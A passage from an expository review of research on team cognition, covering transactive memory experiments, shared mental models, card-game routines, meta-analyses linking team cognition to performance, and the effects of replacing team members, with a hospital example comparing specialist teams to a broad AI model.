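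The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made about 60% fewer assembly errors, even though their members had shared one practice radio. They were no faster. To find out why they made fewer errors, the researchers had two judges watch videotapes of the groups and rate whether members specialised in different parts of the job, worked together smoothly and trusted each other's knowledge. Once the researchers took these ratings into account, the type of training no longer made a significant difference to the number of errors. Later surveys measure the same three signs.

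Two problems weaken the ratings as evidence. A group that is building its radio correctly tends to look well coordinated and trusting, so the judges may have been responding partly to the group's success and partly to what caused it. One of the two judges also knew the researchers' hypotheses and which groups had trained together.

*Training People to Work in Groups* (Moreland, Argote and Krishnan, 1998) describes a follow-up experiment that made the case much stronger. The researchers put 186 students into groups of three and added two kinds of training to the original ones. Some students trained alone and then did a team-building exercise with their future groupmates, in which they wrote a quiz for selecting student mentors. Others trained in groups but were then reassigned to work with people they hadn't trained with. The team-building groups should have done well if joint training helped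 by making people comfortable with each other, and the reshuffled groups should have done well if it taught general lessons about teamwork. Neither did any better than groups whose members had only trained alone. The groups that trained together and stayed together made about half as many errors as the rest.

The same researchers then directly tested what group members knew about each other. They trained 78 students, again alone or in threes, and led them to expect a group test. Instead, each student first described and ranked the radio-building skills of everyone in the group, then built a radio alone. Students who had trained together gave more detailed descriptions of each other and agreed more closely. Their rankings also matched each person's later performance more closely.

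If the benefit comes from knowing who is good at what, teammates might be able to get it by reading about one another's skills. Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky tested this in a study published in 2000, using groups of three and the same radio task. Groups whose members trained apart and then received written information about one another's skills did about as well as groups that had trained together.

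This makes the team's advantage easier to copy, because much of what the groups gained from an hour together seems to have been a small amount of information that someone else could have written down. A hospital could presumably record the same kind of information for a newly assembled team. Moreland and colleagues note that some companies were already building databases of their employees' skills by the 1990s. But the researchers could measure skill at radio assembly in half an hour, and it was unlikely to change before the test. It would be much harder to write down everything a geneticist might contribute to a case.

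Written information helped the radio groups, but assigned specialties hurt the couples. This is likely because the written information described the members' actual skills, while the couples' division of topics came from someone else. A manager who lists a team's experts without consulting the team may hurt it in the same way.

### One directory or many

These experiments used groups of two or three, where a member without a directory can ask everyone. Suppose exactly one of your colleagues knows the answer to a question and you ask them in random order. On average, you will need to ask two people in a group of four and twenty-five in a group of fifty. A perfect directory reduces both numbers to one, so it saves far more time in the larger group.

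Ren, Carley and Argote (2006), in *The Contingent Effects of Transactive Memory*, found a similar pattern in a computer simulation, which they had first compared with laboratory results. Transactive memory saved more time in large groups and in groups whose tasks or knowledge kept changing, but it improved decision quality more in small groups. Argote and Ren later summarised the simulation as showing that transactive memory is more valuable when problems change and knowledge goes out of date. That claim is broader than the original result for changing conditions, which concerned speed. The simulation's results also depend on its assumptions about how people search and learn, so they are limited evidence about real organisations.

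Larger groups need larger directories. Suppose a team has ten people and twenty topics, and each directory entry records whether one colleague knows one topic. If everyone tracks everyone else, each member needs 180 entries (nine colleagues times twenty topics), and the team needs 1,800. If one member does all the tracking, the team needs only that member's 180 entries, and the other nine just have to know to ask that person.

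| | Everyone tracks everyone | One member tracks everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Entries for ten people | 10 × 9 × 20 = 1,800 | 9 × 20 = 180 |
| Entries for twenty people | 20 × 19 × 20 = 7,600 | 19 × 20 = 380 |
| Directories to change when one of ten people learns a new topic | 9 | 1 |

When the team doubles in size, the shared arrangement needs about four times as many entries, and the central one about twice as many. People can keep fewer entries by remembering only the best person for each topic, but somebody still has to notice when the best person changes.

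The central arrangement has drawbacks. Every question takes two steps instead of one, the person in the middle may be busy, and the team loses its whole directory if that person leaves. Mell, van Knippenberg and van Ginkel (2013), in *The Catalyst Effect*, add that a central member with goals of their own might keep the directory to themselves. But they also expected the arrangement to do more than save effort. Someone who can see the full range of the team's knowledge should be more likely to realise that the team needs to combine it, and should ask more pointed questions, which others may then imitate.

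They tested this with 112 teams of three students, who acted as consultants and ranked new food and drink products by profit. Each product required the team to combine several facts. One fact might be that a recipe contained a certain substance, and another that a new law would restrict it. Neither seems important alone, but together they mean the product will soon be illegal. In some teams, one member had all the crucial facts about a given product. In others, the researchers divided the facts by department, so one member might know the recipes and another the law. The researchers also gave each team five directory entries, either all to one member or one or two to each.

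When the facts were divided by department, teams with a central directory made better rankings. They also asked more questions about specific topics, such as whether a product had any legal problems, and discussed the answers more thoroughly. When one member had all the facts about a product, it made no significant difference who held the directory. The central directory's benefit was small. It accounted for about 3% of the variation in teams' scores and, like the couples' lead in 1991, was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test.

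The experiment also didn't compare a central directory with giving everyone a complete one. The researchers kept the total number of entries the same, so nobody in the shared arrangement had more than two of the five. The result therefore applies to teams that can put only limited effort into directories, and suggests giving one person a complete directory instead of giving everyone part of one. Mell and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink when everyone already knows nearly everything about their teammates, and to grow in larger teams. The teams in their experiment were too small to test the second prediction.

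The hospital's three specialists resemble the teams with facts divided by department, because each knows one aspect of the patient. They might benefit from a coordinator who knows less medicine than any of them but has a better idea of what each can answer.

### How directories fail

A directory can be out of date without anyone noticing. If a doctor was once the ward's authority on antibiotics but stopped following the subject four years ago, colleagues may keep asking and the doctor may keep answering as confidently as before. Changes in membership cause a similar problem. Lewis and Herndon describe a laboratory study in which groups that had exchanged one member kept using their old division of work and did worse, unless a coach prompted them to reflect on what the group now knew.

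Transactive memory also fails when each member leaves the same fact to someone else. Wegner and colleagues give the example of a couple in which one partner has always remembered directions and the other suddenly starts to. Until they adjust, they will sometimes both remember a route and sometimes both ignore it. The hospital's safety notice could be missed in the same way because it concerns both a drug and a gene. If all three specialists receive it, the pharmacologist may leave it to the geneticist, and vice versa. The kidney specialist may feel safest deleting it because they have good directories for both colleagues.

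Whole tasks can go undone in the same way. Argote and Ren imagine a market researcher who writes survey questions and moves to a team that has always expected its question writer to handle sampling as well. She assumes sampling is someone else's job, as it was on her old team. Both expectations are reasonable, but the survey may end up without a proper sample.

The radio experiments give some idea of how serious this is. When Moreland and colleagues unexpectedly made students build radios alone, those who had trained in groups did slightly worse than those who had trained by themselves, but not significantly so. Most of them had evidently not left large parts of the job to their groupmates. But they had trained for less than an hour, while someone who has relied on the same accountant for ten years has had much longer to forget how to file a tax return.

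Even when the directory is right, specialisation makes mistakes harder to catch. Seifert and Hutchins observed navigation teams that caught nearly all their errors, partly because members understood each other's jobs. A transactive memory system saves effort by removing some of that overlap in knowledge. If the pharmacologist misremembers which drug a safety notice was about, teammates who never read the notice can't correct the mistake.

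The hardest failure to fix occurs when nobody knows there is a question to ask. In the example of the safety notice, the geneticist knew that genes can affect how the body handles drugs, so they had a reason to consult the pharmacologist. But even a perfect directory doesn't help if the kidney specialist has dismissed a slightly odd salt reading that only the geneticist could explain, because the kidney specialist sees no reason to ask and the geneticist doesn't know about the reading.

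Knowing a colleague's field can still help. Argote and Ren give the example of a materials engineer and a health-care expert who combine their knowledge to create a new material for surgery. Each has to know roughly what the other can do before either can think of working together in this way. A coordinator can also go through the specialties in turn, as some of the students in Mell and colleagues' experiment did when they asked about legal problems. That works best when there are few categories and everyone knows what they are. The students had five labeled categories. A geneticist who asked a colleague "is there anything about kidneys I should know?" would get either no answer or much more information than they needed.

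## Acting together without discussion: shared routines and mental models

Asking a colleague takes time, and somebody has to think of the question first. Practised team members can often skip this step because each predicts what the others will need and acts before anyone asks. In an operating theatre, an experienced scrub nurse, who hands the surgeon instruments, may have a clamp ready as the surgeon finishes a cut. Cohen (2012), in *Perceiving and Remembering Routine Action*, points out that such anticipation saves time as well as reducing the need to talk, since one person can prepare for the next step while another finishes the current one.

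Researchers disagree about what lets teams act together without discussion. Some say the members understand the task in the same way, some that their habits have grown to fit together, and some that the team's thinking consists of the interaction itself. All three could be true of the same operating team, but each suggests a different way to train the team and a different way it might fail.

### A common understanding of the task

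A mental model is a person's picture of how something behaves, which they use to predict what it will do next. In *Shared Mental Models in Expert Team Decision Making* (1993), the psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse argued that team members can anticipate each other when they share enough of these models. The psychologists distinguished models of the equipment, the task, how the team interacts and the teammates themselves, and the nurse with the clamp needs all four.

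| Model of | What the nurse might understand |
|---|---|
| The equipment | The stapler needs reloading after each use |
| The task | Once the surgeon cuts this vessel, somebody has to close it |
| The interaction | An open hand from the surgeon means "next instrument" |
| The teammates | This surgeon prefers stitches to clips |

The surgeon and the nurse need enough shared knowledge to expect the same next step. They can have that without the nurse knowing how to operate or the surgeon knowing how the nurse lays out the tray.

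A transactive memory system depends on members knowing different things. *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) explains that a shared mental model depends instead on how similar and accurate members' knowledge of the task and the teamwork is. The two overlap in the directory, which is members' knowledge of who knows what, because a team works better if its members agree on it.

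The hospital's three specialists need both. Only the pharmacologist has to know how the patient's four drugs interact, but all three have to know what they are trying to decide. If the pharmacologist thinks the question is how far to reduce a dose, and the geneticist thinks it is whether to stop the drug, they may give each other accurate answers to different questions. This could happen even if their directories were perfect. A broad model working alone avoids this mismatch because it has no colleagues, though it can still pick the wrong question.

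Shared expectations also affect what people can leave unsaid. *Distributed Cognition in an Airline Cockpit* (1996), by Hutchins and Tove Klausen, analyses a video of an airline crew in a flight simulator, with close attention to who could hear or see each piece of information and what crew members could assume the others had heard. Suppose a controller clears the aircraft to climb to 33,000 feet, and both pilots hear it over the radio. One reads the number back and the other sets it on the instruments, and neither has to tell the other what the controller wants. If 30,000 appears on the display instead, the pilot who expected 33,000 has a reason to speak. Silence usually means that things are going as expected, provided both pilots heard the controller.

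### A routine made by two card players

People can usually say something about what they expect from their colleagues, but they find their own habits much harder to describe. Psychologists distinguish memory for facts from procedural memory, the memory for how to do things, such as riding a bicycle. Cohen describes procedural memory as fast and hard to put into words, and says it takes little attention and fades slowly. It can also trigger an action in a situation that only resembles a familiar one.

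Organisational routines have much the same strengths and weaknesses. In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, Cohen and Bacdayan (1994) proposed that this is because each member keeps their own part of a routine in procedural memory. To watch a routine form, they had pairs of people repeatedly play a card game called Target the Two.

The game uses the 2, 3 and 4 of hearts and of clubs. Each player holds one card that the partner can't see. One card lies on a target space, another lies face up, and two lie face down. The pair finishes a hand by getting the 2 of hearts onto the target. The players take turns either swapping their card for one on the table or passing. One player, the Colorkeeper, may swap with the target only if the two cards are the same colour. The other, the Numberkeeper, may do so only if they have the same number. The experimenters pay the pair jointly,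 and pay more for finishing quickly.

Egidi (1995), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated the experiment with 32 pairs and printed every pair's moves for one of the deals. It has a neat solution in four moves:

| | Colorkeeper holds | Numberkeeper holds | Face-up card | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal | 2 hearts | 4 clubs | 2 clubs | 3 clubs |
| Colorkeeper takes the face-up card | 2 clubs | 4 clubs | 2 hearts | 3 clubs |
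| Numberkeeper takes the face-up card | 2 clubs | 2 hearts | 4 clubs | 3 clubs |
| Colorkeeper swaps with the target | 3 clubs | 2 hearts | 4 clubs | 2 clubs |
| Numberkeeper swaps with the target | 3 clubs | 2 clubs | 4 clubs | 2 hearts |

The opening move looks like a blunder because Colorkeeper gives up the 2 of hearts, the card the pair wants on the target. It makes sense only if Numberkeeper will pick that card up and then wait for Colorkeeper to put the other 2 in place. Five of the 32 pairs played the hand this way. Another pair began with the same move, but Numberkeeper never picked up the 2 of hearts, and they had not finished after 20 moves.

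Six other pairs solved the same deal in five moves with a different plan. Numberkeeper picked up the 3 of hearts and put it on the target, which let Colorkeeper place the 2 of hearts directly. Either plan works, but both players must follow the same one, because the plans differ in who places the final card. Pairs that play repeatedly learn at least one of the plans together. After that, seeing a particular card is enough to prompt each player's next move. Cohen reports that experienced players get their next card ready while they wait for a move they know their partner is about to make.

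Cohen and Bacdayan looked for four signs that a pair had formed a routine: faster play, more reliable play, recurring sequences of moves, and occasional use of a familiar sequence when a shorter one was available. The pairs showed the main characteristics of organisational routines. The fourth sign is the strongest evidence, because players who thought through every hand would also get faster with practice but would have less reason to repeat a sequence that didn't suit the cards.

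The experimenters then had the players exchange roles and put the 2 of clubs on the target. The new game was a mirror image of the old one, so players who worked out each move from the rules should have adapted easily, while those who relied on habit would have habits suited to the other role. Wollersheim and Heimeriks (2016), in *Dynamic Capabilities and Their Characteristic Qualities*, made the same change with 84 pairs, who had first played up to 40 hands and were firmly told not to talk during play. The change hurt pairs that had settled into a routine, but its effect on their winnings varied widely. Some pairs earned more than before, even among those that did relatively badly in the new game.

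### Where the routine is

Egidi doubts that players memorise whole sequences, because there are far too many possible deals. He argues that each player learns a few personal rules, such as "if the 2 of hearts is face up, take it". A rule may depend on the cards or on what the partner has just done. When the two players' rules fit together, they produce an orderly sequence that looks planned.

This is some of the best evidence so far that a team can have an ability no member has alone. Colorkeeper might know all of their own rules and still be unable to write down the pair's routine, since half of it depends on Numberkeeper's rules. But the ability is modest. The game has six cards, and anyone who could see all of them could work out a good solution without a partner.

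Some features of a routine can also arise without a partner. Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni (2023), in *Target-the-Two*, had 480 visitors to a music festival in southern Italy play a one-person version of the game on tablets. In the first 16 hands the same plan was always best. In the next 16 the deals were random, and the other plan was better about half the time. Several people kept using the familiar plan when it was worse, whether or not they had mastered the first half. In a pair, switching plans can also confuse the partner, so a team may find it even harder than an individual to abandon a routine, though the festival experiment could not test this.

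### Paying attention to the whole

Unlike a card game, much teamwork changes from one occasion to the next. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied flight operations on US aircraft carriers, where the deck moves, aircraft land and take off close to each other, and a small mistake can kill people. They concluded that operations on a modern carrier are so complex that no one on or off the ship can know all the tasks and their order. Nobody could therefore hold a complete mental model of the work for others to share.

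One of them, Karlene Roberts, later wrote a more ambitious account of the flight deck with the organisational theorist Karl Weick. *Collective Mind in Organizations* (Weick and Roberts, 1993) defines collective mind as "a pattern of heedful interrelations of actions in a social system". People in such a system contribute their own actions (contribution), picture how those actions connect with everyone else's (representation), and fit what they do to the needs of the joint task (subordination).

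For example, a sailor sets the cables that stop landing aircraft, adjusting them for each aircraft's weight. This work is the sailor's contribution. The sailor also has a mental picture of the landing, in which the pilot is less than a minute away and the officer guiding the aircraft is waiting to hear that the cables are ready. Subordination means reporting when that officer needs to know, even if the sailor would rather finish something else first.

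A second sailor could make the same adjustment purely from habit, and on an ordinary landing an observer might see no difference. But if the approaching aircraft is a heavier type than the schedule listed, the sailor who has the landing in mind is more likely to notice. Weick and Roberts call this heed, a term they take from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle for acting carefully, critically and attentively. They distinguish heed from a group's experience of working together. A team can work together for years and still be heedless, and presumably a fairly new one can be heedful.

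However, Rochlin and colleagues found that almost everyone involved in landing an aircraft takes part in a constant loop of conversation and verification, so the flight deck is a poor example of coordination without words. People keep telling each other what is happening even though they know their jobs well. This suggests that highly practised teams can act without discussing what to do next, but still talk a great deal when mistakes are dangerous, to check that they all understand the situation in the same way.

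### Team cognition as something people do

In *Interactive Team Cognition* (2013), Nancy Cooke and three colleagues argue that team cognition is an activity carried out through members' interaction, rather than a store of shared knowledge. They therefore want researchers to study teams where they work and measure how they behave, such as who passes which information to whom and when. A questionnaire that compares members' mental models would miss most of this interaction.

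The theory affects how teams should train. If good coordination comes from shared knowledge, members should learn each other's jobs, but if it comes from interaction, they should practise interacting under varied conditions. Jamie Gorman, Cooke and Polemnia Amazeen compared these approaches in *Training Adaptive Teams* (2010), using 26 three-person crews that operated a simulated drone. One member flew it, one planned the route and one photographed targets, so each needed information from the others.

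Some crews learned a standard procedure for exchanging information. Others received cross-training, in which members learned about each other's roles. For the remaining crews, the experimenters disrupted the usual exchanges during training, so members had to find other ways to get information to each other. The crews flew nine missions, three of which tested how well they coped with something new.

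Crews trained with disruptions did significantly better than the others on two of the three test missions. Cross-trained crews did best on the third, and cross-training increased members' shared knowledge of their teamwork. Crews that had learned the standard procedure adapted least well.

These results are evidence against the idea that more shared knowledge always makes a team more adaptable. Shared knowledge may still matter, since the cross-trained crews did best on one of the tests, and with fewer than ten crews per method on average, a few unusually good crews could have affected the results. For a hospital, perhaps the most useful finding is that crews trained in the standard procedure did poorly. A team that practises one way of exchanging information until it runs smoothly may be badly prepared for when that method fails.

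### When everyone expects the wrong thing

Cohen retells a story from the 1962 Cuban missile crisis about a shipload of Soviet soldiers ordered to land in Havana without attracting attention. They put on civilian clothes as instructed, then formed neat ranks on the dock and marched away. Nobody had decided to ignore the order, but standing together on a dock was apparently enough to set off the drill.

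A team can keep following a routine in this way even when each member could explain why it no longer fits. A false shared mental model is harder to escape, because the members who might object believe it too. In 1949 a fire at Mann Gulch in Montana killed 13 firefighters. Weick argues in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993) that the crew expected a fire they could surround by ten the next morning, and kept to that view as contrary signs built up. When firefighters saw their colleagues behaving calmly, this seemed to confirm that the fire was ordinary, though they might all have been taking their cue from one another.

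Team members can detect a difference between their mental models more easily than a mistake they share. Niler and colleagues suggest that people who work in the same place can discover mismatches in their models because they interact often. If one pilot expects to climb and the other expects to descend, they will find out almost immediately. But if both misheard the controller in the same way, each will do what the other expects. Smooth coordination in a practised team is therefore weak evidence that the team has understood its situation.

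The same problem could affect the hospital's specialists. If all three have come to think of the patient as a kidney case, each will offer the facts that seem relevant to kidneys, and the discussion may go smoothly even if they are wrong. A broad model can fix on the wrong diagnosis too. A team may include somebody who sees the case differently, but this becomes less likely as its members come to think alike.

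### Can a team notice in time?

Weick and Roberts reply to this worry that heedful people attend to how events are unfolding as well as to their own tasks, so they notice when a familiar action has stopped fitting. They state that errors decrease as heedful interrelating and comprehension increase. In his essay on Mann Gulch, Weick adds that members can protect a group by keeping all its roles in mind, so that any of them can take over a role that falls vacant.

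The claim is plausible, but the flight deck provides limited support for it. Weick and Roberts used carrier operations to illustrate their theory. Heed may explain why carriers run safely, but so may their strict training and many layers of checking. The argument also risks being circular, because an observer who knows that a crew avoided an accident will find it easy to describe that crew as attentive. A proper test would measure heed first and count errors afterwards.

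Wollersheim and Heimeriks came closer to this with their card players. They ranked the 84 pairs by how much they earned after the first change of rules, then combined pairs from the same half of the ranking into 21 four-person groups of good adapters and 21 of poor ones. All the groups then played a larger version of the game that required four people to coordinate. The good adapters used more suitable sequences of moves, and their coordination grew more efficient as they played. They also acted with more deliberation, which fits the idea that teams adapt better when members keep thinking about what they are doing. But the researchers sorted the players by past success rather than making some of them more deliberate, so the better groups may simply have contained people who were good at the game and were therefore free to think.

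The drone experiment is stronger evidence that a team can learn to cope with departures from routine, because the researchers chose each crew's training. But it measured adaptation, which is only part of what Weick and Roberts describe. A crew may handle a broken communication link well once it knows the link is broken and still be slow to realise that a target is in the wrong place.

Paying attention also slows people down. Among the festival players who had mastered the familiar plan, those who looked for alternatives needed fewer moves but took longer, and did no better overall. Among players who had not mastered it, those who explored were slower and often failed to find the better plan anyway. A team that questioned its routine at every step would lose much of the speed that makes the routine useful.

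One compromise is to stop and check at a fixed point. Cohen notes that highly practised surgical teams have adopted safeguards against operating on the wrong side of the body, an error their fluency makes them prone to. For instance, a team might pause before the first cut while someone reads out the patient's name and the side to be operated on. This takes a few seconds and doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a mistake.

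Such a check works because somebody already knows what is likely to go wrong. Practice probably narrows a broad model's advantage most on work of this kind, where the same steps and errors recur and colleagues can learn what the others will need. But if none of the hospital patient's three specialists has seen such a case before, they can't anticipate which of their facts a colleague will need, so they will have to discuss it.

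## How much team cognition adds to performance, and what is lost when members change

Some groups of specialists will handle that discussion better than others. Researchers have measured thousands of teams to find out how much of the difference comes from team cognition, the way members' knowledge fits together. Team cognition includes both transactive memory systems and shared mental models. Teams with better team cognition tend to perform better, but how much better depends a good deal on who judges the performance.

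### Surveys and direct tests

In a laboratory, a researcher can hand out facts and later count how many of them a group uses, but this is impossible with a consulting team whose members bring years of varied experience. For teams like these, Lewis (2003), in *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field*, offered a survey of 15 statements that members rate on a five-point scale. The statements cover specialisation (whether members know different things), credibility (whether they trust what their colleagues know) and coordination (whether they work together smoothly). One credibility statement, quoted in *Transactive memory systems scale for couples* (2015), is "I did not have much faith in other members' expertise", and agreeing with it lowers the score.

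Lewis tested the survey on 124 laboratory teams, 64 teams of business students working as consultants, and 27 teams in technology companies. The scores correlated with other measures of transactive memory, and researchers have used the survey widely since.

The survey detects a transactive memory system only indirectly, through its effects. Lewis and Herndon caution that no single effect is enough evidence. A team may score high on coordination because it has a strict boss and a detailed schedule, even if nobody knows what anyone else is good at. Only high scores on all three parts of the survey suggest that the team has a transactive memory system.

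Even then, the survey records only what members believe, so a team that trusts a confident but mistaken colleague can score well on credibility. Austin (2003), in *Transactive memory in organizational groups*, checked whether members were right about who knew what in established groups at a large clothing and sporting goods company. Austin also measured how much relevant knowledge each group had, how specialised it was, and how far members agreed about who had it.

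Groups that scored higher on a combination of these four measures were better at meeting their goals, and both outsiders and members rated them more highly. The same was true for directories of members' useful contacts outside the group. The method takes more work than a survey because the researcher must first find out which skills matter in each workplace.

Shared mental models need a different kind of test. Researchers often ask each member to rate how closely each pair of concepts from the task is related. Software then turns each member's ratings into a network and calculates how similar the networks are. Other researchers ask members whether they see the task in the same way. The methods vary so much that *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 23 studies mainly to see how the choice of method affected the results.

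### How strong the link is

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and is 0 if knowing one measure doesn't help to predict the other. Random error in either measure makes a correlation look weaker than it is, so a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, usually corrects for this:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

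Reliability is the share of variation in scores that doesn't come from random error. If the two measures had reliabilities of .85 and .90, an observed correlation of .33 would become .38 after correction for unreliability.

Those happen to be the observed and corrected correlations between team cognition and performance in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010), also by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus. This meta-analysis covered 65 studies and 3,738 groups. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues repeated it with 128 studies in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (2017).

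| Corrected correlation with performance | 2010 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| All team cognition | .38 | .35 |
| Shared mental models | .32 | .39 |
| Transactive memory | .44 | .29 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other can account for. For the 2010 result this is .38 × .38 = .144, so differences in team cognition account for about 14% of the differences in performance. The rest comes from things such as talent, effort, money, luck and the difficulty of the work. If both measures follow a bell curve and you pick two teams at random, the one with better team cognition would perform better about 62% of the time.

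That is a respectable result for a single feature of a team, but it partly overlaps with other features. Members who know each other's skills also tend to like each other and to plan well. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus calculated that team spirit and teamwork behaviour together accounted for 11.6% of the variation in performance, and that adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%, a gain of 6.8 percentage points. In the 2017 update, the gain was 5 points.

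The overall figure barely moved between the two meta-analyses, but shared mental models and transactive memory changed places. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that teams have become more specialised and more scattered, and so depend more on a shared understanding of what they are trying to do. The numbers also fit a less interesting explanation, which is that early studies of transactive memory overestimated its benefits. If the update kept the older results unchanged, the transactive memory results it added had an average observed correlation of only about .17, compared with .37 in the original set. (The update's totals are a little uncertain, because it counts 4,943 teams in its whole database but 7,775 in its main analysis of performance.)

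Teams also vary a lot around these averages. In the 2010 analysis, the middle 80% of true correlations probably ran from .17 to .59. Transactive memory's correlation with performance was .30 in decision-making teams, .47 in teams that carry out physical work together, such as military crews, and .54 in project teams, which do some of both. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had expected it to matter most in decision-making teams, because those teams have to combine different people's knowledge. The hospital's three specialists are a decision-making team, so the average correlation for transactive memory may be too high for them.

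Bachrach, Lewis and colleagues (2019) pooled 76 studies in *Transactive memory systems in context* and found that teams whose members had more varied information tended to have weaker transactive memory systems. The people who would gain most from knowing what their colleagues know may therefore find this hardest to learn. Transactive memory was also more strongly linked to performance in countries where people more readily accept differences in power and feel more loyalty to their own group, so results from one country may not apply to another.

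Niler and colleagues concluded from 107 studies that team cognition matters most when a team has little else to help it work well, for example when its members are in different places or nobody has clear authority. Three specialists from different departments who meet over video to discuss one patient would fit that description.

### What the correlations leave open

In many studies, the people who describe the team's cognition also judge the team's success. Someone who enjoys working with the team may give high marks to both. Correcting for random error doesn't remove this bias, because it pushes both scores in the same direction.

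In the 2010 meta-analysis, the correlation between team cognition and performance was .44 when supervisors, clients or team members rated performance, but .31 when researchers used an objective measure, such as the number of targets a crew destroyed in a simulation. The second figure corresponds to just under 10% of the variation in performance. Fausett (2024) found a larger gap in a doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Task Process and Task Structure on Transactive Memory Systems*. The correlation between transactive memory and team outcomes was .65 when the outcomes came from self-report surveys and .34 when they came from human observers, or 42% and 12% of the variation in outcomes.

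Zhou and Pazos (2020), in *Empirical perspectives of transactive memory systems*, found that transactive memory was more strongly linked to how members felt about their team than to how well the team performed. Its link with outcomes did not depend on how researchers had measured it. Together with Fausett's result, this suggests that, when interpreting a study, who judged the outcome matters more than which questionnaire the team filled in. In 2026 *Small Group Research* accepted *Measurement Matters*, another meta-analysis of transactive memory and team outcomes.

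Success can also improve the ratings, as it may have done when judges watched the radio groups. Measuring cognition before performance reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a team may have succeeded for years before anyone surveyed it. Experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, and the radio experiment still matters because the researchers decided which students trained together.

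An even larger gap is that the correlation between team cognition and performance doesn't show how teams compare with a single broad AI. Suppose ten teams score between 41 and 50 on a test, and one person with all their knowledge would score 80. The correlation could be .38, or even a perfect 1, and every team would still score at least 30 points below that person. If the person would have scored only 30, the correlation would be the same, because it compares the teams only with each other.

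The meta-analyses therefore indicate that a hospital that improves its specialists' team cognition can probably expect somewhat better decisions, but the correlations don't show how much of the gap with a broad model this would close.

### Do groups have a general intelligence?

All of these measures concern how well a particular team's knowledge suits its work. Other researchers have studied whether some groups are better than others at almost everything. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever the tests have in common "general intelligence". In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups.

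Researchers gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first of two studies, one statistical factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores across the tasks. This factor, called collective intelligence, also predicted how well the groups later played draughts against a computer.

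Members' average intelligence was only weakly related to the factor. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and if members shared the conversation fairly evenly. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because women did better on the test of reading emotions.

If that is right, a hospital could improve a team's general ability by changing how its members talk to each other. In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed the data and argued that the factor explained too little of the performance on most individual tasks to count as a general ability. They also showed that a few groups that made little effort could create the appearance of one, because such groups do badly at puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation alike, which makes scores on those tasks rise and fall together.

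Woolley and two colleagues published a reply defending their interpretation. A larger analysis, *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), later combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, and concluded that how members collaborated predicted this factor better than their individual skills did.

The pattern no longer depends on a few small samples, but researchers still dispute its cause. Woolley also worked on the 2021 analysis, and an independent group had reached a very different result. In *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017), Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people, in which members' individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They argued that choosing clever people is the best way to form a clever group.

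The answer matters less for the hospital than it might seem, because most of the tasks in this research need little specialist knowledge. A group that takes turns well may quickly solve a visual puzzle, where everyone can see all the pieces, but its members may still not recognise that one person's fact about kidneys bears on another's fact about genes. Taking equal turns could also waste time if only one member knows anything useful about the question.

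### Replacing one member

A team can lose in a day some of what it gains from its members' knowledge of each other. When a pharmacologist leaves, for example, the team loses what they knew, and colleagues' mental directories of who knows what still point to someone who is no longer there. The replacement has to start almost from scratch, whereas the owner of a broad model can start another copy with the same knowledge.

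In an experiment reported in *Group cognition, membership change, and performance*, Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues (2007) found that assembly groups that exchanged one member but kept their old division of work did worse than groups that had kept all their members. The groups that exchanged a member also did worse than groups in which everyone was new to each other, so the damage did not simply grow with the number of people who left.

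A team that keeps its old division of work after a member is replaced can do worse than a group that starts without one. Suppose that in a group of three, Ines does the wiring, Jo sorts the components and Karl checks the work against the instructions. Karl leaves and is replaced by Lena, who is very good at sorting components but bad at checking. Ines and Jo keep the jobs that suit them and leave the checking to Lena. Three strangers would have had to ask who was good at what, and might have given Lena the sorting.

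Lewis and Herndon, two of the researchers on that study, trace the poor performance to how the groups learned, stored and retrieved information, not to gaps in their knowledge of who knew what. Handing out a list of the newcomer's skills may therefore not solve the problem, because a group can read the list and still divide the work as it always has.

Coaching did solve the problem. After a coach prompted them to reflect, the groups with a new member did better than groups that had never lost anyone. Part of that gain may have come from the pause itself, which might also help a stable group. Still, the newcomer was probably not a serious handicap if a few minutes of reflection could put the group ahead.

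### Groups organised around a hub

How much a group suffers when its members change also depends on who talks to whom. Argote, Aven and Kush (2018), in *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*, put students into 109 groups of four and had them write a small program for collecting and filtering news articles. Members sat in separate rooms and communicated only by text message. In the fully connected groups, all four members could message each other, while in the hub groups, three members could exchange messages only with the fourth.

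Each member received information about a different part of the programming tool, so the group needed all four members. After a 30-minute practice session, the researchers replaced a randomly chosen member in some groups. The newcomer received the same information as the person who had left, but had missed the practice. The groups then had 30 minutes to write the program and a short session to think of ways to improve it. At the end, everyone filled in Lewis's survey.

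The table compares errors and ideas with those of fully connected groups that kept all their members.

| Group | Survey score | Errors | New ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, same members | 55.1 | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Fully connected, one member replaced | 52.4 | 0.72 more | 1.28 fewer |
| Hub, same members | 50.9 | 0.67 more | 1.76 fewer |
| Hub, one member replaced | 52.9 | 0.92 fewer | 0.40 fewer |

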